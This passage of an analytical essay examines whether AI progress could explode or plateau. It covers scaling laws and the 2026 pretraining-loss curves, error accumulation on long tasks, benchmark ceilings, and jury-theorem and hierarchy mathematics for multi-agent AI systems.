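Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might therefore have several phases. Progress would at first be exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI shortened each round of research. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, progress would be exponential again but much faster, until damping brought it to a plateau.

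### Why early data cannot reveal the curve

Suppose that AI capability, A, starts at 1 and time is in years. If dA/dt = A^2, then A reaches 10 after 0.9 years and infinity about five weeks later. Adding a small damping term, so that dA/dt = A^2 − A^3/1000, delays A from reaching 10 by less than a day but prevents it from ever passing 1,000. Nobody measures AI capability precisely enough to detect such a difference while A is still below 10.

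An accelerating growth rate is not enough to identify a singularity. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would still be finite at every date. Whether growth has a singularity depends on the whole future course of the curve, so Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the growth equation.

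World population shows how extrapolating growth can go wrong. It grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model, which Thorstad cites, fitted it with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion.

### Sceptics and replies

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) accepts that machines will become more intelligent than people but gives six arguments against runaway growth. One is that a system could improve itself forever without doubling its intelligence, if its first gain were half its starting intelligence and each later gain were half the one before (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …).

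Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that the gains from successive improvements could instead shrink like the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, whose sum grows without limit, and that a more capable system may find better improvements. Ord's theorem shows why the difference matters, since gains that halve each time would leave a ceiling even if infinitely many rounds took only an afternoon. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy has data showing which pattern AI systems follow.

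Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own intelligence. By 2016, for example, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but people were still the ones improving deep learning itself. Yampolskiy considers this probably the strongest of the six objections, though a system that surpassed people at everything would also surpass them at AI research. The objection is weaker now because AI systems help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

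Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion, because their prediction requires rapid growth to continue over many orders of magnitude. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability can have large effects, citing the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, when the easiest ideas were still available, cannot show that such returns will last. He is right, but the same caution applies to evidence of slowing growth.

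Thorstad is also concerned about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest cannot speed up, the whole becomes only ten times as fast. This supports the idea that generation times have a minimum, but progress could still be fast by human standards, because a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year.

Thorstad's argument from performance is weaker. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, which Thorstad takes as a sign that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. But the gains in chess and Go look linear only because Elo ratings are logarithmic.

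In Ramez Naam's growth curves, almost any increase in difficulty prevents runaway growth. This also looks too pessimistic under Jones's equation, in which difficulty increases whenever β is above zero but growth is still explosive as long as β is below λ. Naam would be right if research difficulty rose as steeply in AI as it has in the economy as a whole.

Davidson and colleagues extend the argument from AI software to a network of research fields that make one another more productive. Their model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas, so no single field has to be explosive. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks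 do not change this if tasks are automated fast enough. Trammell and Korinek were more cautious in an earlier review, concluding that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not be enough on its own to cause one.

The six-year figure is the date on which the equation reaches infinity, not an estimate of how far software efficiency could rise on a given set of chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had already considered in 2025 how AI systems might repeatedly shorten their own training, but they did not suggest that this could continue indefinitely. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that further improvements cannot reduce. The forecast may also be too early if Trammell is right that standard models assume research can absorb any number of AI workers.

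## Measured returns to scale in single AI systems

Whether AI research speeds up or slows down depends partly on how much AI systems improve as developers put more resources into them. Developers have measured this for years, mainly through pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

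*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.30 for 10%. The loss on a whole text, also called log-perplexity, is the average loss over its tokens.

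### The scaling law

For a given way of building models, loss falls with computing power roughly as follows:

loss = E + a/C^b

C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to measurements. The term a/C^b shrinks as compute grows but never reaches zero. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because some of the text is unpredictable. For example, no reader can work out a stranger's phone number from the words before it.

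Suppose E is 1.7, b is 0.15 and a model has a loss of 2.1, which is 0.4 above the floor. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes 29% of whatever is left above the floor:

| Compute | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.100 | – |
| 10 | 1.983 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 1.900 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 1.842 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 1.800 | 0.041 |

The fourth increase gains about a third as much as the first and takes a thousand times as much extra compute. The formula therefore has both diminishing returns and a hard ceiling, at least for predicting this text.

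Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues established the pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their formula had no floor, though they expected the trend to flatten eventually. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues added a floor of 1.69 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and their other constants imply a value of about 0.15 for b. They also found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text used to train them. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as an earlier model, Gopher, and used about the same training compute. It did better because it learned from more than four times as much text.

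E is much less certain than the formula suggests. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the 2022 paper and got a floor of 1.82. The difference between the two estimates is larger than the gain from the first tenfold increase in the table. As Genewein and colleagues say, scaling laws have predicted progress well over limited ranges, but simple versions have sometimes broken down.

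Even an exact value of E would not be a ceiling on intelligence. Suppose a web page prints a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The number determines the factors, so they are predictable in principle and add nothing to the lowest possible loss, but nobody knows how to find them with an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. A model that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore need abilities that no person has. Since every model in the fits failed to predict such text, the fitted E probably includes some loss that a better predictor could remove.

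### The loss curves of 2026

For several years the leading companies kept their models' losses secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in a post arguing for shared safety limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company kept out of training, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

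The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to at least 45%. Because these probabilities multiply across tokens, the improvement makes a correct text of 1,000 tokens about 10^82 times more probable.

Loss fell very unevenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The scaling law does not predict this acceleration. If compute grows tenfold every year, each row of the table above represents one year, and each year's gain is smaller than the last.

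According to LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power almost at once. If so, the steep stretch is a period of catching up and should end once the backlog is used up. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

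The measurement may also be at fault. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss per token. Suppose a model gives "chocolate" a 10% chance as a single token, for a loss of 2.30. If the word were split into two tokens, and the model gave the first a 10% chance and was then certain of the second, the average loss per token would be 1.15. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their loss per token looks lower. The change at GPT-4o could distort the early part of OpenAI's curve, but it would not by itself produce a steep fall in 2026.

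OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, but Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether each unit of compute reduced loss more than before or OpenAI just used far more compute. The chart shows that pretraining had not stopped improving, but it does not show how close the models are to the floor on loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki includes the unknown floor among four problems with the measure. At the recent pace, loss would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in less than eight months. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around that level but does not know what they will be.

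### Progress that loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own falling curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

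Pretraining loss can miss large differences in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability still rose among downloadable reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, about half as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable reasoning models. The plausible range is 35% to 75%.

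A model could also have infinite loss and still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues imagine one that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text that contains one is infinite. In ordinary models, ability does rise as loss falls, but as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart, nobody had worked out beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A plateau in loss would therefore not imply a plateau in what AI systems can do.

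### Small errors and long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, any mistake ruins it, and a system gets each step right with probability p. The system finishes with probability p^n, which falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps with an even chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

The feasible length of a task, like the time between failures, grows about tenfold with each tenfold cut in the error rate. It has an upper limit only if the error rate cannot fall below some level above zero. If one step in every 1,000 depends on a fact the system cannot know, no improvement in reasoning will take it past 693 steps with a 50% chance of success. An irreducible error rate that hardly matters for a single question can therefore severely limit a long project. Feedback may raise the limit. A system that found and repaired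 nine out of ten such mistakes could reach 6,931 steps.

METR first estimated that the time horizon it uses to rate AI systems doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives a newer estimate for recent models of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. If every step of a task had the same chance of error and nothing else affected the horizon, that chance would have to fall by nine-tenths every year. Under the scaling law in the table, a tenfold increase in compute removes only 29% of the reducible loss. Error rates need not follow loss, but the comparison suggests that the horizon has grown for other reasons too, such as practice on long tasks and better recovery from mistakes.

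*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested whether real models behave as the formula assumes. Each model was given a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or recall facts, so the test measured only how reliably it carried out steps. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even where the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn.

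But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and the growing length of the record explained only part of the fall. When Sinha and colleagues put more wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns, the model made more mistakes on later ones. They call this effect self-conditioning. Making models larger did not eliminate it, but letting them reason before each answer greatly reduced it.

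Even a slight decline in accuracy shortens the tasks a system can finish. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.02 percentage points with every step, the system has an even chance of finishing 47 steps, compared with 69 if the rate stays at 1%. Self-conditioning looks like a limit of the single agent, because a fresh copy that received only the correct total would not see the old mistakes, although somebody would still have to know that the total was correct.

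### Returns to longer reasoning

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. Writing a chain of thought therefore lets a reasoning model do more calculation before it answers, and check its work. Users can get better answers by using more computation when they run the model, without training a new one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning in those months, so the data cannot separate the two causes. One of the study's four measures, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such restricted conditions. The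 faster progress may therefore depend on models having room to experiment.

Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's first reasoning model, showed accuracy on a mathematics competition rising roughly with the logarithm of the compute spent on thinking. If each tenfold increase in thinking added ten percentage points, a system that scored 40% with 1,000 tokens would need 100 million tokens to score 90%.

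People could make better use of extra time than the AI agents of 2024. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave human experts and AI agents the same AI research problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems. But it shows that an agent can reach a practical ceiling on a task while people are still making progress, which means the agent's own limits set the ceiling.

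How much extra thinking helps also depends on the task. In a long sum, where each step is easy, twice as much thinking allows about twice as many steps. In an exhaustive search, extra thinking helps as little as extra agents do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that some models also make better use of extra tokens than others. That difference might explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026 while broad indices of capability did not. METR presents the idea in a research note that received less review than its usual reports.

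### Broad measures and the human level

The best known of these indices is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief*. The index gained 14 points in the first eleven months and 15 in the next eight, so progress sped up somewhat, but by far less than sevenfold.

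The meaning of a point on the index depends on the assumption that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises. Under this assumption, equal gains in points multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, much as in Elo ratings. The index leaves out how much compute each gain took, so it cannot show whether returns to compute are falling.

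The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, is a more concrete measure. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2's odds of success were about 27 times those of the best agent in October 2025.

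This index will stop at 100% however capable AI becomes. A system that just matched the professional on every project would get the same score as one that did far better work. Most benchmarks have a similar limit, because people wrote the questions and the answers. Some level off below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong. If 3% are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 97%. When scores on a benchmark bunch up near the top, it means developers need a harder test, not that intelligence has stopped growing.

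Results so far are strong evidence against a general ceiling at the human level. With such a ceiling, AI systems would stall near human performance on many unrelated tasks, including tasks where much better results are possible. Instead, chess and Go programs surpassed the best human players without stalling, and in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. On freelance projects, the best agent still falls short of professionals more often than not, but its score is rising fast.

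These measurements reveal very little about where a higher ceiling might be. Two curves can fit every measurement so far and still have different floors, as the two estimates of E show. Tests that compare AI with people also lack a useful standard once AI is clearly better. Open problems in mathematics are an exception, because a computer can check a proof that no person was able to find.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

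AI has advanced especially quickly where a computer can check the result. One reason is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Raschka considers the focus of much recent work. A model tries a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The method works well for proofs and code, which a computer can mark easily, but no existing program can reliably mark a company strategy or a novel.

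In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI's strong results in mathematics are a poor guide to how quickly it will improve at management or policy. But agents have also improved at freelance projects, which often require judgement about quality, so the widening gap does not mean that AI has reached a ceiling on open-ended work.

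The difficulty seems to come partly from the feedback and partly from the task. Human judges can give feedback on a novel, though they are slower and less consistent than a proof checker. The results of a 30-year economic plan or a long drug trial take years to arrive, and neither extra training compute nor extra agents would shorten the wait.

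## The mathematics of voting, error and hierarchy

When no computer can check an answer, a group of agents can at least vote on it. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. Later mathematicians extended his work to cover shared mistakes, several levels of voting and unreliable messengers, and economists studied the benefits and drawbacks of hierarchies.

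### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each member of a group independently chooses the right one with probability p. If p is above 1/2, the chance that a majority vote is right rises toward 100% as the group grows. With p = 0.6, a group of three is right 64.8% of the time and a group of 101 about 98%. If p is below 1/2, the majority's chance of being right falls toward zero as the group grows.

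To see why, add two voters to a group with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both newcomers join the losing side. When the vote is that close, the majority is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. The newcomers therefore correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − p) × p² and overturn a right one with probability p × (1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever p is above 1/2. When p is exactly 1/2, as in calling a fair coin, extra voters don't change the group's chance of being right.

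A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent, because they may still have heard the same evidence. If a witness lies convincingly, most of the jury will probably be wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a dilemma. Votes become independent only once everything the voters share, including the evidence, is held fixed. But in some cases that evidence will be misleading, and each voter will then be more likely to be wrong than right. The entry therefore defends only the conclusion that larger groups tend to be more reliable, and rejects the stronger one that huge groups are infallible.

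### Correlated errors

Give each voter a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the voters are independent, the variance of the group's average score is p(1 − p)/N, where N is the number of voters. If any two voters' scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

An independent group would have the same variance if its size were

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

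This is the effective number of agents. However large N becomes, it never exceeds 1/ρ:

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred agents count as about nine independent agents, and a million count as about ten. Adding more agents can't raise that limit, but halving the correlation would raise it to 20. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits the variance formula to Boland and Ladha, who studied correlated juries around 1990. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found a similar limit for experts estimating a number and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

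*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number of agents to approximate the majority's accuracy. If a million agents are each right 60% of the time and their correlation is 0.1, the majority is right about 74% of the time. If the agents were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong.

The approximation can mislead, because a majority's accuracy depends on more than the average correlation. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves that a very large majority fails on exactly those questions where shared circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right. For example, imagine two large groups whose members are right 70% of the time on average:

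- In group A, each member has a 60% chance of being right on half the questions and an 80% chance on the other half.
- In group B, each member has a 73.3% chance on nine questions out of ten and a 40% chance on the tenth.

Both groups have a correlation of 0.048, so by the formula each is equivalent to at most 21 independent agents, and the approximation gives both an accuracy of about 98%. But if group A is large enough, its majority vote is right on every question, and correlation only increases the number of agents needed. Group B's majority vote gets one question in ten wrong however large the group becomes.

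AI models seem to share such blind spots. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measures error correlations among downloadable language models from different developers. At those correlations, a majority vote among infinitely many agents, each right 80% of the time, would still be wrong on 4% to 18% of questions.

### Voting in levels

The simplest model of recursive combination is a vote of votes. Three agents vote, their majority counts as one vote in a group of three such groups, and so on. A group of three is right if all its members are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives the effect of one level:

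p → 3p² − 2p³

If each agent is right 70% of the time, one level raises this to 78.4%, two levels to 88.0% and three levels to 96.0%. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the same three levels lower it to 35.2%, 28.4% and 19.7%. Like a single large vote, a hierarchy therefore raises accuracy when agents are right more than half the time and lowers it when they are right less than half the time.

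Three levels of three-way votes take 27 agents. In one flat vote, the same 27 agents would have an error rate of 1.4% instead of 4.0%. The hierarchy does worse because it discards the margins of victory. A group that votes 3–0 passes up the same answer as one that votes 2–1. Eight wrong agents can therefore outvote 19 right ones if they form 2–1 majorities in the right groups.

In return, nobody has to read more than three votes. If reading a vote takes a second, one person needs 27 seconds to count the flat vote, while the hierarchy takes nine because the groups at each level work at the same time. The hierarchy requires 39 readings in total, instead of 27. The groups could avoid the loss of accuracy by sending up their tallies instead of just the winner, because the tallies add up to exactly the flat vote. But few kinds of work can be summarized so briefly without losing information.

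Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, prove a general version of this point. An agent that sees all the members' reports and makes the best use of them can never do worse than a hierarchy that summarises the reports on the way up. Hierarchy becomes useful when no agent can read everything. For example, an agent that can take in 100,000 tokens can read 100 reports of 1,000 tokens each. Two levels of such agents can draw on 10,000 reports, and three levels on a million.

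Liu and colleagues also ask whether a fixed amount of computing power is better spent on many agents or on one stronger agent. Suppose agents are only slightly better than chance, and a single agent's margin above 50% grows as its computing power raised to some exponent β. Each level of groups of three multiplies a small margin by about 1.5 and requires three times as many agents, so the hierarchy's margin grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.37. Extra computing power therefore helps the hierarchy more if β is below 0.37, and the single agent more if β is above it. This comparison ignores the resources used by messages between agents and applies only while the margin is small. Liu and colleagues tested the theory in simulations that share its assumptions, so the results don't establish how well it fits real agents.

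### Mistakes in the combining step

A computer can count three votes without error, but merging three reports takes judgement. Suppose that whoever combines the group's answers reports the wrong result with probability ε. The combiner is then right if the majority is right and the report is accurate, or if the majority is wrong and a mistake happens to reverse it. One level now has the effect

p → ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

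The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem in a 1956 paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. He was encouraged by animal brains, which carry out long chains of computation with noisy components. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) sets out von Neumann's analysis, which leads to a sharp threshold.

The threshold is easiest to find by following the margin above chance. Write p as 1/2 + d. A perfect vote of three turns the margin d into 1.5d − 2d³, and the combiner's mistakes multiply the result by 1 − 2ε. For very small margins the d³ term hardly matters, so the margin grows only if

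1.5 × (1 − 2ε) > 1

which means that ε must be below 1/6. Larger margins grow by a smaller factor, because of the d³ term, so if small margins shrink then all margins do. When combiners make mistakes at least one time in six, adding levels eventually reduces any group to guessing.

The next table starts with agents who are right 70% of the time:

| Combiner's error rate | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | Unlimited levels |
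|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 5% | 75.6% | 81.5% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 72.7% | 75.4% | 77.8% | 85.4% |
| 20% | 67.0% | 64.7% | 62.9% | 50.0% |

Even below the threshold, the combiners' mistakes limit the hierarchy's accuracy. If combiners make errors 10% of the time, a hierarchy of agents who are each right 70% of the time can never exceed 85.4% accuracy, and with agents who are right 90% of the time, accuracy drops to 87.8% after one level. A hierarchy that improves on the accuracy of weaker agents can therefore be less accurate than a single good agent.

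Larger groups tolerate more mistakes. By Sun's formula, the threshold rises from 16.7% for groups of three to 23.3% for groups of five and about 44% for groups of 101. William Evans and Leonard Schulman found a limit that applies to any combining rule, not just majority votes. With three inputs at each step, large-scale computation cannot be reliable if more than about 21% of the steps go wrong. For tree-shaped arrangements, Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller showed that the exact limit is von Neumann's 1/6, so a better combining rule would not help. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) describes how these researchers developed von Neumann's scheme, and *On reliable computation by noisy random Boolean formulas* (2012) notes that exact limits are now known for every odd number of inputs.

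Shared mistakes lower the error rate that a hierarchy can tolerate. In Liu and colleagues' model, the members of a group sometimes all give the same answer and otherwise vote independently. If the correlation is 0.5, a hierarchy of three-member groups can tolerate errors in only 10% of its messages, compared with 16.7% when all votes are independent. The 10% figure is likely too high for copies of one AI model, because it depends on each group's shared mistakes being independent of every other group's.

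### Dividing a task

Voters all answer the same question, but members of an organisation usually do different parts of a job, so their mistakes accumulate, just as one agent's mistakes accumulate over a long task. If 81 agents each do one part of a project, 40 more combine the parts in threes, and any mistake ruins the result, 99% accuracy at each of the 121 steps gives the project only a 30% chance of success.

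Aksu shows that checking can prevent this collapse. If a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four. An agent who is right 55% of the time starts with odds of 1.22 to 1, and five independent approvals raise them to about 1,250 to 1, or 99.92%. Majority voting would need about 1,400 independent agents to reach a similar level, according to Aksu's conservative formula.

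Seven such checks on each of the 121 steps would keep the whole project's failure rate below 1%, even with agents who are right only 55% of the time. But a right answer would pass all seven checks only 21% of the time, so each step would take about nine attempts on average. Each check must also add new evidence. Seven copies of one model rereading the same answer may provide little more evidence than one check, and a checker that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones does not change the odds that an answer is right.

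Dividing a task also saves less time than one might expect. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that must happen in order limits the gain from working in parallel. If a fraction s of the work is sequential and N agents share the rest perfectly, the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

When 5% of the work is sequential, ten agents finish 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 agents 16.8 times as fast and 1,000 agents 19.6 times as fast. No number of agents can make the job more than 20 times as fast, because the sequential 5% still takes as long as before. This is the same kind of bottleneck that Thorstad raises about AI research.

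John Gustafson, another computer scientist, replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. Suppose a survey needs five hours of planning and 95 hours of interviews. With 95 interviewers it takes six hours, about 17 times as fast as one person. If 9,500 interviewers collect 100 times as many interviews, the survey still takes six hours, while one person would need 9,505 hours, so the group is nearly 1,600 times as fast. Amdahl's law limits how soon a group can finish a given job, but a group can do far more work in the same time if the extra work divides well.

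### What hierarchies cost and save

Economists have studied the same trade-offs in companies. Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that a company's size is limited by how much of its managers' intentions is lost as they pass down the hierarchy. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed on a story or a picture one after another. In one, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat.

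In Williamson's model, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) restate in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, each manager has s subordinates, and each subordinate carries out a fraction α of what the manager intends. If there are n levels, counting the top manager, output is proportional to

(αs)^(n − 1)

If each manager has five subordinates, there are 625 workers four levels below the top. With 90% fidelity at each level, their output matches 0.9^4, or about 66%, of the top manager's intentions, so they do the work of about 410 workers with perfect fidelity.

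Output still rises with every level, since 0.9 × 5 is well above 1, but the cost of wages limits how many levels the company can profitably add. Suppose everyone earns the same wage, including managers, and each worker's worth of useful output brings in twice that wage. With four levels below the top, the company takes in the equivalent of 820 wages and pays 781, for a profit of 39. A fifth level raises income to 3,691 and the wage bill to 3,906, so the company loses money. This is a practical ceiling, because a larger company would produce more but not enough to cover its wages.

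Other economists questioned whether this limit exists. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued that a company can grow without limit if workers can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller also thought that effective monitoring could let organisations grow indefinitely. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments, and reply to Marris and Mueller that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. That is true, but a manager can avoid making copies of copies by sending the original instruction directly to every worker, as Genewein and colleagues suggest an AI chief executive could. Some control would still be lost, because workers can misunderstand the instruction and have to summarise what they send back up.

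Roy Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) studies delay in a group that has to add up a list of numbers, where each member can read one number or one subtotal per minute. One person needs 40 minutes to add 40 numbers. If eight people add five each and a manager then adds their subtotals, they need 5 + 8 = 13 minutes. Without the manager, they can finish in eight. In the sixth minute, four of them each add a colleague's subtotal to their own. Two of those four do the same in the seventh minute, and one of those two does it in the eighth.

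However many people help, they need at least seven minutes, because after the first minute, how many numbers one subtotal covers can at most double each minute. For a million numbers, the minimum is 21 minutes. In a well-designed hierarchy, delay therefore grows very slowly as there are more numbers to add, but it never stops growing. In Radner's fastest arrangements, people near the top also read raw data and some reports skip levels, so they don't form the neat pyramid of a company chart. Adding is an unusually easy case, because a subtotal contains everything the next person needs.

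The best shape for a hierarchy also depends on the cost of delay. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs the cost of delayed decisions against wages and finds that managers near the bottom should generally have more subordinates than those near the top. If only time matters, every manager should have the same number.

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gives a different reason for having levels. Learning takes time and money, so teaching everyone to solve rare problems would be wasteful. Workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest up. Suppose each of 100 workers faces ten problems a day and can solve nine. They pass the remaining 100 problems to ten specialists, who solve 90 and pass the last ten to one expert. Together, the 111 people solve 1,000 problems a day, although the expert could handle only ten alone.

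This kind of hierarchy applies scarce expertise to more problems, but it can't solve a problem that the expert can't, however many people work below. Garicano's reason for having levels also changes for AI agents, because copying a trained expert model costs almost nothing, so every agent could be an expert. Levels would still save money if the expert model cost much more to run than a simpler one that could handle the common problems.

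### Diversity and ability

A group might outperform its best member if the members get stuck in different places. Lu Hong and Scott Page set out to prove something like this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, agents look for the best of a finite number of solutions. Each agent has a fixed method for improving a solution and stops when the method no longer helps. When one agent gets stuck, another continues from the best solution found so far.

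Suppose there are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Agent A can turn solutions 1 and 2 into solution 4, but gets stuck at 3. Agent B can only turn 3 into 4. Averaged over the four starting points, A ends with 3.75 and B with 2.75, so A is the better agent. But ten copies of A that start at 3 get stuck there, while A and B together reach 4 from any starting point.

The theorem extends this to large populations. It assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that one agent is better than all the others, and that for every solution short of the best, some agent can improve it. A large enough random group will then contain every kind of agent, so it will never get stuck. The top performers from a large enough population, however, will all be copies of the single best agent, so they will get stuck in the same places.

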